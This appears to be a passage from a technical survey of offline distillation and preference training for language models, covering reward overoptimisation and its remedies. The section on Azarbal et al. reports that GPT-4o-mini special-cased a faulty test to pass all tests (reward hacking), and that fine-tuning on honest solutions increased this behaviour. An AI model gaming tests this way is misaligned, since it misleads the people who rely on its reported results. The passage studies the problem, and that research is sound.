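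Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a term of this form, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

V_T(finished response) − V_T(prompt).

The value of the prompt is the same for all responses to it, so it cannot affect their ranking. If the final value is also the same for all responses, the ranking stays unchanged even when the teacher's intermediate values are wrong. Adding the teacher's log-probability for each token could change the ranking, because those terms don't cancel as the intermediate values do.

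But the final state of a text is the entire response, so its value can differ from one response to another. The proof by Kwon and colleagues overlooks this. With a reference policy included, their loss for a pair simplifies to

−log σ(g − α(V_T(x, y_w) − V_T(x, y_l))),

where g is the implicit reward gap and α sets the teacher's influence. If the two final values are equal, this is the DPO loss and the teacher has no effect. If they differ, the teacher does have an effect, but the guarantee no longer applies. TVKD is therefore better understood as DPO with a margin, which asks for a wider gap when the teacher values the preferred response more.

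It is also unclear how well V_T measures quality. Adding the same number to every logit shifts V_T but leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, so training on probabilities alone doesn't determine V_T's level. In a test on preference pairs, the summed shaping term picked the preferred response 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the log-probability and 50% for random guessing.

Students trained with TVKD still scored higher on MT-Bench (3.97) than those trained with ADPA (3.73) or DPO (3.70), using the same Llama models as in the ADPA table but a different judge. TVKD also won 52.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons with ADPA on one dataset and 54.9% on another. The comparison did not include ADPA+.

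### Lightning OPD: storing the teacher's probabilities

ADPA compares the teacher with its own earlier version. On-policy distillation (OPD) compares it with the student, usually by having a live teacher score the student's new responses throughout training. The advantage of a token is

A_t = log π_T(y_t|s_t) − log π(y_t|s_t),

where π_T is the teacher. Training raises the token's probability if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does, and lowers it otherwise.

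Wu, Han and Cai (2026) at NVIDIA developed an offline version of this method in *Lightning OPD*. The starting model, π_ref, writes one response to each prompt, and the teacher computes the log-probability of every token once. During training, only the student's term in A_t changes. The average offline update equals the average online update at the start, when the student is still π_ref. The two can differ more as the student moves away from π_ref.

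This simple version often fell short of training with a live teacher. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the common practice of using one model to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning and another as the later teacher. Their remedy, which they call teacher consistency, is to use the same model for both. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on text from Qwen3-32B but used QwQ-32B as the later teacher, the student's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 63.1%, slightly below the starting model and 6.8 points lower than with Qwen3-32B throughout. With a live teacher, the same mismatch lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Their theorems give only an upper limit on the bias from a mismatch, so the evidence that it does harm comes from these experiments.

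With a consistent teacher, stored scores worked about as well as live ones.

| Student | Teacher | AIME 2024: start | Live teacher | Stored scores | GPU hours, live | GPU hours, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 72 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 63.7% | 68.5% | 69.9% | 120 | 30 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the small leads over the live teacher mean little. Of the 30 hours spent on the larger student, writing the responses took 10, scoring them took 4 and training took 16. These figures leave out supervised fine-tuning, which a developer may have to repeat with new examples to make the teachers match. Storing the scores also saves memory. A 30-billion-parameter student fit on one eight-GPU machine, but not together with its teacher.

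In *Lightning OPD 2.0*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) relax the consistency condition. A different teacher may give a token a low probability because the reasoning is wrong, or only because it prefers another wording. They assume that differences in style recur across unrelated responses. For each token, they use responses to other prompts to estimate the usual difference between the teacher and the starting model, then subtract it. If the teacher's log-probability is 2 lower than the starting model's and the usual difference is 0.5, a difference of 1.5 remains. With mismatched teachers, this method improved on Lightning OPD by 3.1 and 1.0 points in mathematics for two students, and by 1.4 points in code for both. The subtraction would also remove corrections that the teacher makes often, such as those for a habitual error.

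Some gains may not require consistency. He and colleagues trained the coding agent GLM-4.5-Air on stored scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which comes from another company and splits text into different tokens. GLM-4.5-Air then solved 39.7% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro, up from 35.8%. In their other experiments, storing the scores cut GPU hours by 59% to 73%.

### One probability or many

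Teacher consistency was not enough to make Lightning OPD work for agents that search for information over many steps. For each of two teachers, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on the teacher's search sessions, then applied Lightning OPD with the same teacher. The student got worse on all five question-answering benchmarks.

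| Teacher | Start | Live teacher | Lightning OPD | DistOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 47.8 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 49.5 |

The numbers are average F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. DistOPD is the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose.

On fixed text, Lightning OPD minimises the squared advantage of each stored token. The loss reaches zero when the student gives that token the same probability as the teacher, regardless of how the student divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

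| Token | Student at first | Teacher | Flattened student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poor alternative | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Good alternative | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The flattened student has an advantage of zero on the stored token, although it now assigns a higher probability to the poor alternative than to the good one. With a live teacher, the student would sometimes write the poor alternative and receive a negative score for it. Sun and colleagues proved that the average live update is zero only when the student's whole distribution matches the teacher's.

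The students did become flatter and moved further from their teachers. The search task also started with more disagreement between student and teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, 27% of tokens had an advantage below −0.4, compared with 13% in mathematics. The proof shows that flattening satisfies the loss, but not that it caused the drop in accuracy.

Storing the full distribution would solve the problem but take too much space. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, 17,000 responses of 10,000 tokens each would need about 50 terabytes. The offline method in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) keeps only the teacher's K largest probabilities. DistOPD stores the most likely tokens under both the teacher and the starting model at selected positions, and groups all other tokens into one remainder. Its cache was at most 4.2 times as large as Lightning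 OPD's and stayed under 8 GiB. Training with DistOPD took 13.8 GPU hours with Qwen3-32B, compared with 13.6 for Lightning OPD and 146 with a live teacher.

DistOPD gives the remainder's probability its own target, so moving more probability there raises the loss once the remainder is above that target. He et al. tried a loss that covered only the student's top K tokens, and GLM began to repeat itself badly while the loss kept falling. They found that this loss can push probability out of the scored tokens even when student and teacher agree.

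### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

OPD trains the student to match the teacher. A reward model only scores responses, so a student trained on its scores can learn to write better responses than any model in the pipeline wrote before. In the formula for the optimal policy, OPD is equivalent to using log(π_T/π_ref) as the reward with β = 1, because multiplying π_ref by π_T/π_ref gives exactly π_T, with Z(x) = 1. Even a token better than the one the teacher would choose gets a negative score if the teacher assigns it a low probability. ADPA and TVKD don't aim to copy the teacher, but they also depend on what the teacher learned from preference training.

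In offline training, the teacher's errors also stay in the data. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026), Ai, Lin and colleagues had the teacher attempt each training problem, then varied the weight of the student's stored responses to problems the teacher failed.

| Weight on problems the teacher failed | Average of three mathematics benchmarks |
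|---|---|
| Full | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| Reduced weight that varies by response | 57.1% |

Discarding responses to problems the teacher failed was not the best choice, because the teacher can still give useful scores for parts of a solution it didn't write. To set the varying weights, Ai and colleagues first train a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved. Responses to the failed problems get more weight, up to 0.35, if this training made them more likely. Two thirds of the gain came from reducing the weights uniformly, which needs no extra model. The full method doubled the GPU time of Lightning OPD, from about 11 to 22 hours, though live-teacher methods took 36 to 48.

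DistOPD also limits the teacher's influence by keeping the target close to the starting model. At the selected positions, the target is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) π_T^λ, where π_ref is the starting model and π_T is the teacher. Results were stable for λ between 0.25 and 0.75, but the score on one benchmark dropped sharply at λ = 1, where the target is the teacher alone.

Neither remedy gives the student a reason to surpass the teacher. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, propose a target that does, by maximising expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the teacher instead of from the starting model. The derivation is the same as before, with the teacher in place of π_ref, and the optimal policy is

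π_T(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose a teacher gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. With the scores from the example and β = 1, the tilted probabilities are 0.592, 0.363, 0.040 and 0.005. The student's most likely choice is A, while the teacher's was B, and the expected score rises from 1.05 to 1.54. The tilted policy can never do worse than the teacher on this objective, since copying the teacher is one of the options. But if the reward is wrong, a higher value of the objective doesn't mean better responses.

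In the method that Yu and colleagues tested, the teacher is the student model itself with extra information in the prompt, such as a worked solution. The method samples responses from both during training and applies a DPO-style loss that always treats the teacher's response as the better one. It is not offline and uses no reward scores. An offline version could instead fit the gaps between reward model scores, with the teacher's stored log-probabilities in place of the reference policy's.

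## When the reward model is wrong

The formulas so far treat the stored scores as correct. A real reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments, and a student trained on its scores learns its mistakes as well.

### How scoring errors reach the student

With a small β, as shown earlier, even a half-point scoring error can greatly distort a response's probability. Random errors partly cancel, because the student learns from thousands of responses and can't easily memorise the error in each. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if the scorer adds a point for every hundred extra words, every stored pair of unequal length trains the student to write more, and a student that fits the data perfectly learns the whole bias.

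The student also extrapolates beyond the stored responses. The longest may have 300 words, but a student that has learned to favour length can write 600. The reward model might have given such responses low scores, but in offline training it never scores them. The training run doesn't reveal the drift either, because the loss measures only the fit to stored text.

Suppose the four-response example has a fifth response, E, which the reference policy generates once in a thousand samples. The other four share the remaining probability equally. E is as bad as D, with a true score of −1, but the reward model gives it 5. The table shows the optimal policy for this reward model.

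| β | Probability of E | Average score from the reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 3.68 | 0.19 |

Both averages rise at first. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward model's average more than doubles, but the true average falls below that of the reference policy. This overoptimisation would have been hard to predict by checking the reward model on the reference policy's own responses, since it scores 99.9% of them correctly.

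Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of human judges to label the data for a second reward model. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

### Overoptimisation in offline preference training

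DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss), each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

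The win rates fitted a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support the hump more than this particular formula.

Larger models overoptimised less, and so did models trained with IPO. The 6.9-billion-parameter model with IPO showed little or no decline. This is encouraging for score matching, because IPO is the squared loss with the same gap for every pair. But a finite gap removes only one cause of overoptimisation. Probability can still move to responses outside the dataset, as in the earlier example with only A and D. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all caused this in a small simulated task with a single preference pair.

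In the summarisation runs, small models tended to generalise from length. Length alone predicted the implicit reward of new responses much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then declined.

The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs both had little relation to the win rate. For IPO they were weakly related to it, but only because larger models had both better statistics and higher win rates. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also warn against using the validation loss to decide when to stop. A developer can instead sample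 responses from saved checkpoints and have them judged by people or by a scorer not used in training. Training stays offline as long as these samples are used only for evaluation.

Research since 2024 has focused on remedies. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the training data, and *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) addresses over-optimization together with corrupted labels and excessive length. The remedy designed specifically for score distillation is older and uses several reward models.

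### Training against the worst case

Fisch and colleagues start from a set S of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the best worst-case result:

max over π, min over r in S, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π[r] is the policy's average score under reward model r, and E_ref[r] is the reference policy's. Subtracting the second removes any constant offset between reward models, so the objective compares gains. If S contains a reasonable reward model, a policy with a large worst-case gain also gains under that model. A small S may contain no good reward model, while a very large one will contain some reward model that penalises any change, which keeps the policy at the reference.

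Their Theorem 2 reduces the problem to finding the optimal policy for each reward model in S and comparing them. According to the theorem, the solution is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference policy, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is false for some sets S, such as {r, −r}, which contains two opposite reward models. Whatever a policy gains under r it loses under −r, so its worst-case gain is at most zero, and the KL penalty can only lower its value further. The reference policy has zero gain and zero penalty, so it has the best worst-case value, 0. But it isn't one of the two candidates unless r gives every response the same score. With the four original responses and β = 1, the optimal policy for r gains 0.99 under r, loses 0.99 under −r, and has a KL divergence of 0.44. Its worst-case value is therefore −1.43, and the other candidate's is the same.

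The error is in the step of the proof that swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. The proof justifies the swap by stating that the objective is linear in the reward and "convex" in the policy (it is concave, as a maximum requires). But the swap also requires the set of reward models, S, to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neither the theorem nor the proof in the appendix assumes this, and the paper describes S as a list of k models.

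Adding the weighted averages to the set makes the theorem true. This doesn't change the original problem, because a weighted average of several gains is never below the lowest gain. For {r, −r}, the equal-weight average is zero everywhere, so its optimal policy is the reference policy, which is the correct solution.

The corrected solution generally matches a blend of reward models instead of a single one. Suppose a second reward model scores A to D like the first but correctly gives E a score of −1. With β = 0.5, the worst-case solution puts a weight of about 0.4 on the faulty model and 0.6 on the accurate one, which gives E a blended score of 1.38. At that score, E keeps exactly its reference probability of 0.1%, while the probabilities of A to D, on which the models agree, change. The policy's average true score is 1.84, compared with 0.19 when the faulty model is used alone.

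In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimise

min over r in S of L(r, π) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where L is the squared loss on score gaps and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The forward KL term is an average over the reference policy's responses, so minimising it amounts to imitating those responses. A developer can sample them once and store them.

The minimum in this loss selects the reward model that the policy already matches best, not the one that rates the policy worst. The forward KL term makes the loss cautious, even with a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues show that, in that case, the penalised loss corresponds to a worst case over all reward models whose score gaps lie within some average distance of the original's. That set is convex, so the problem with Theorem 2 doesn't arise. With several reward models, the corresponding set is a union of such neighbourhoods, which usually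 isn't convex.

### Five reward models and a length bias

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues built preference data with a known flaw. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and relabelled all the pairs with it, so that they could measure true quality exactly. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 examples from the relabelled data, keeping the oracle's labels but selecting pairs so that the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. This selection made length a misleading guide to quality.

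All the policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. The policies first learned from human-written summaries. The researchers compared DPO and IPO with four variants of their own:

| Method | Reward models | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | One, trained on the same biased pairs | No |
| Pessimistic distillation | One, trained on the same biased pairs | Yes |
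| Pessimistic ensemble | Five, with different length biases | Yes |
| Pessimistic DPO | None | Yes |

For each training set, the ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary won a different share of the time: 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80%.

Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. The methods differed most when the data favoured short summaries, whereas the oracle generally tends to favour long ones. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins, and the ensemble was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from one reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching scores rather than from the penalty.

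Plain distillation used no information that DPO lacked, since its reward model learned from the same pairs. The ensemble had an advantage over DPO because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the flaw and chose five reward models that differed in their length bias. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on data favouring long ones. They also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, which requires no such knowledge, and it brought no gain. The result therefore supports ensembles as a defence against a suspected bias, but gives little reason to expect protection against a bias that nobody has thought of, which all the members may share.

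Matrenok and colleagues' finding that score-based training avoided length bias has a similar condition, since they used a scorer built to resist it.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no bias added, the gains were small. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble against starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distillation against starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
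| DPO against starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Compared directly, plain distillation and DPO were exactly level.

### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

A forward KL penalty does little to stop the policy from moving towards responses the reference policy rarely writes. If the policy halves the probability of everything the reference writes and gives the other half to these rare responses, the forward KL divergence rises to only about log 2, or 0.69, however rare they were. The ordinary penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), increases with their rarity, but only logarithmically. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the ordinary penalty is too weak when the data covers the possible responses poorly.

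Let w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let e be the reward model's error on a response. The average error on the policy's responses is the average of w|e| over reference samples, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of w|e| ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²).

The last factor measures how accurate the reward model is on reference samples, which a developer can test. The factor before it measures how much the error can grow once the policy has moved away from the reference. The average of w² is the chi-squared divergence up to constants, so this divergence limits how far accuracy on reference samples carries over to the new policy's responses.

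In the example with E, the reward model's average squared error on reference samples is only 0.036. For the optimal policy with β = 0.5, the average of w² is about 340, which gives a bound of √(340 × 0.036), or 3.5. The actual average error is also 3.5. The policy's KL divergence is only 3.7, because it uses the logarithm of the 583-fold increase in E's probability, which is 6.4.

Huang and colleagues therefore penalise both divergences. The optimal policy then satisfies

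w + log w = (r(x, y) − c(x))/β,

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For high-scoring responses, w is the larger term on the left, so the probability ratio grows roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. The table applies both penalties to the faulty reward model.

| β | KL only: probability of E | KL only: true score | Both: probability of E | Both: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
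| 1 | 4.9% | 1.37 | 0.4% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.19 | 0.7% | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −1.00 | 3.2% | 1.90 |

The stronger penalty is too conservative at β = 1, but it allows a much smaller β before the reward model's error dominates. It doesn't remove the error, since E still has a probability of about 99% under both penalties at β = 0.003.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w in the loss. It also clips the resulting gap, since w can be very large for a long response. The same substitution would work in the squared loss on score gaps. Huang and colleagues use such a loss in a second algorithm, for preferences that no single score can represent, but their experiments test only χPO.

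χPO provably competes with any policy that the data covers well. The number of examples it needs depends on the coverage of that one policy, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. In one example from the χPO paper, the reference policy writes a safe response half the time and each of two risky responses once in 2n samples on average. One risky response is excellent and the other is worthless, but a dataset of about n examples may well contain neither, in which case the data can't show which is which. If the reward model has them the wrong way round, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless response a probability of 96%. Using both the KL and χ² penalties reduces this to about 0.5%, and almost all the rest goes to the safe response.

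The same paper proves that adding an imitation term to DPO, as in pessimistic DPO, doesn't give this guarantee unless the set of policies the model can represent is convex, which is unrealistic for neural networks. (This condition concerns policies and is separate from the one missing from Theorem 2, which concerns reward models.)

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

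| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapsed with a small β and long training, and χPO did not. But the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so the lower rows partly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. At each method's best setting, the difference is within the margin of error. On this evidence, χPO makes training less sensitive to a bad choice of β or to training too long, but doesn't improve the best result. The guarantee also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is of little use for estimating how much data a real model needs.

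The theory also assumes that the stored responses come from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues point out that this is false for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models whose probabilities are unavailable. Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small DPO adapter on each. It scores each response by the lowest of the adapters' probabilities, after adjusting them to be comparable, so a response becomes likely only if it has a high probability under every adapter. The method beat DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, though the proof covers only policies with a separate parameter for each response. Generating responses also takes more compute, because the exact version samples from one adapter and rejects responses that are unlikely under the others. The more the adapters' probabilities differ, the more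 samples it needs.

Barla and colleagues take the minimum score for each response separately, which is stricter than taking the minimum of the average score over all responses. Someone with several reward models could do this before offline distillation by putting their scores on a common scale and storing the lowest for each response. This would catch E if at least one of the reward models scored it correctly, but it would miss an error that they all make.

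### When the selected answers are correct

Even a scorer that judges every final answer correctly can pass on bad behaviour if the stored text contains more than the answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) showed this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case. Such programs counted as reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

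The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini generate solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. For each problem they sampled ten solutions, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. A language model judged the solutions, and the researchers checked many of the final 146 by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions.

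On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. A model trained on its own honest solutions with the instruction left in place hacked less. The increase probably came from the reasoning before the code. Half of the selected solutions mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a note that one was wrong. In one solution, the model considered building in a workaround and then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning raised the probability of all this text, including the thoughts about hacking.

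This agrees with the formula for weighted imitation, in which the student converges to the sampler's distribution times the weight. Here the sampler was a model instructed to hack, and the weight removed only the solutions that ended in a hack. Azarbal and colleagues tested only imitation, but matching score gaps would in principle treat this text differently. Two correct solutions with equal scores have a target gap of zero, so the loss does not train the student to prefer the one that discusses the tests.

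They also trained other models on the same solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text, though such patterns may contribute.

The study is small, covering one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They reported that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. A reader objected that this comparison changes both the solutions and the instruction, and that a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to. The researchers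 say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

The practical lesson for offline training is to record the prompt that produced each stored response and to score the reasoning as well as the answer. The effect may also be useful in reverse. Azarbal describes a later method, recontextualization, in which the model writes responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains on them under prompts more tolerant of it.

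## Comparison with online training and with preference pairs

A developer with a good reward model can store its scores and train the language model to fit them, turn the scores into preference labels for DPO, or keep the reward model running to score new responses throughout training. These options are hard to compare when the prompts, samples and judge also differ. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA compared them while keeping nearly all of these factors fixed.

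### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

The reference policy generated the stored responses, and one reward model both scored the training data and evaluated the results. The offline methods included DPO, SimPO, KTO and two losses that use the scores themselves: the KL loss, which compares target probabilities, and the squared loss, which compares score gaps. The online runs sampled four new responses to each prompt during training. Some used scores from the reward model that evaluated the results. Others used a reward model that the researchers trained on the stored pairs, as a developer with only human labels would have to do.

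The table shows how often the judge scored the trained model above the starting model on new lmsys prompts.

| Training | Responses per prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline SimPO | 2 | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Offline KTO | 2 | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Offline KL loss | 2 | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline KL loss | 4 | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Offline squared loss | 2 | 63.3% | 72.1% |
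| Offline squared loss | 4 | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Online KL loss, judge's scores | 4 | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online squared loss, judge's scores | 4 | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online KL loss, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online squared loss, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3% | 52.6% |

The 8B figures are averages over three runs, with margins of 1.6 points or less except for KTO. Each 70B figure comes from a single run. In offline training of the 8B model, DPO, SimPO and the KL loss had similar results, while KTO and the squared loss did worse. Using four responses instead of two had no consistent effect.

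Online training with the judge's scores did best and needed less data. The 70B online runs covered at most 13% of the prompts, about 16,000, while the offline runs made a full pass over all 120,000. The squared loss gained the most from live samples on the 8B model, rising from 60.1% to 77.9%. With live samples, it is equivalent to REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an established reinforcement learning algorithm, so its poor offline results don't show that the loss is bad in general. But it was less stable than the KL loss, and several runs crashed.

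With the learned reward model, online training barely improved on the starting model. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, the overoptimisation described earlier. Online training therefore outperformed the other methods only when the scorer remained reliable on the new responses. Sun and colleagues did not try distilling the learned reward model offline, although a developer with only human labels would want to know how that compares. Offline distillation would score only responses like those the reward model had learned from, which might limit overoptimisation.

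### When scores help more than labels

DPO used only the order of the two scores, while the KL loss also used the gap between them, but they performed about equally well. The judge's average scores for the smaller model were also nearly identical, at 5.503 for DPO and 5.496 for the KL loss. The size of the gap therefore seems to add little when the labels are correct and the responses come from the reference policy. Tuning also makes a tie more likely, because Sun and colleagues tried scaling constants η from 1 to 100, and the KL loss can behave like DPO at the high end if that works best. At 100, a score gap of just 0.05 gives a target probability of 0.993, which is almost a hard label.

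Other studies found that scores worked better than preference pairs, and misleading data explains part of the difference. In the experiment by Fisch and colleagues, score matching beat DPO when the data was biased towards short summaries. On dialogue data without added bias, the two methods performed equally well, as they did in NVIDIA's experiments.

The source of the responses may matter too. NVIDIA's pairs came from a single model, so their score gaps probably varied less than those in UltraFeedback, which mixes strong and weak models. A label that treats all gaps alike loses less information when the gaps are similar. But Pandey and colleagues also used reference samples, and soft labels still did somewhat better than hard ones.

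Many comparisons of scores with preference pairs change both the loss and the information it uses. In the conversation tests by Matrenok and colleagues, REBEL, which fits raw score gaps, matched or trailed DPO, while QRPO, which fits quantiles, matched or beat it. Training on scores therefore seems to beat training on preference pairs only with some limit on extreme score gaps.

The choice of judge can also affect whether an advantage shows up in the results. Matrenok and colleagues used a benchmark that corrects for length, so avoiding DPO's length bias could help a model's result. NVIDIA also used its scorer as the judge, so avoiding a bias in the scorer could only have lowered a model's result. The studies support using scores when labels may mislead or when the gaps between responses vary widely. They give less reason to expect scores to help when the pairs are clean and the reference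 policy wrote the responses.

### Why offline training can leave the data behind

Online training predictably wins when it can consult the true judge about any response. Its advantage is harder to explain when the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, since new samples then bring no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, online training usually still does better.

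One explanation is coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO and IPO can fail completely when the reference policy doesn't cover every response the trained policy might give, even with a very good fit on the reference policy's own responses.

Suppose that a reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. The first two both have a reward of 0, so the reference policy is already optimal. If training ends with an implicit reward of −0.1 for both, then with β = 0.1 each keeps a probability of 0.5 × e⁻¹, or 0.184, and the third response gets the remaining 0.632. The squared error on each of the first two is only 0.01, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. If the third response starts at 10⁻³⁰ instead of zero, as it might in a real language model, the divergence is about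 43 and the KL penalty about 4.3, which is still far worse than not training.

Song and colleagues proved this for DPO and IPO and conjectured that it holds for similar offline losses. It also holds for the squared loss on score gaps, because both implicit rewards are off by the same amount, so their gap is correct and the loss is zero. With an absolute target, the loss would be nonzero, but only 0.01.

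Online RLHF is safer because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so the penalty appears once the policy starts to write the third response. The best policy's divergence from the reference policy is also bounded. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the reference policy has an objective of at least −R. A policy that does at least as well has an average score of at most R, so its KL penalty is at most 2R and its divergence is at most 2R/β.

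The guarantees differ in the same way. In both cases, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the rewards on reference samples. For DPO, C is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all policies. For RLHF, it is the largest ratio over policies whose divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β. C is never larger for RLHF than for DPO and may be much smaller, but it can still be enormous, as in the earlier example with a faulty reward model.

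If the missing KL penalty is the problem, adding it should help even without new scores. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains with DPO on stored pairs and estimates the KL penalty from new, unscored samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 result from 28.4 to 30.7. Its win rates on summaries were still below those reported for PPO, so the penalty seems to account for only part of online training's advantage. Swamy and colleagues also point out that SimPO does well with no reference policy.

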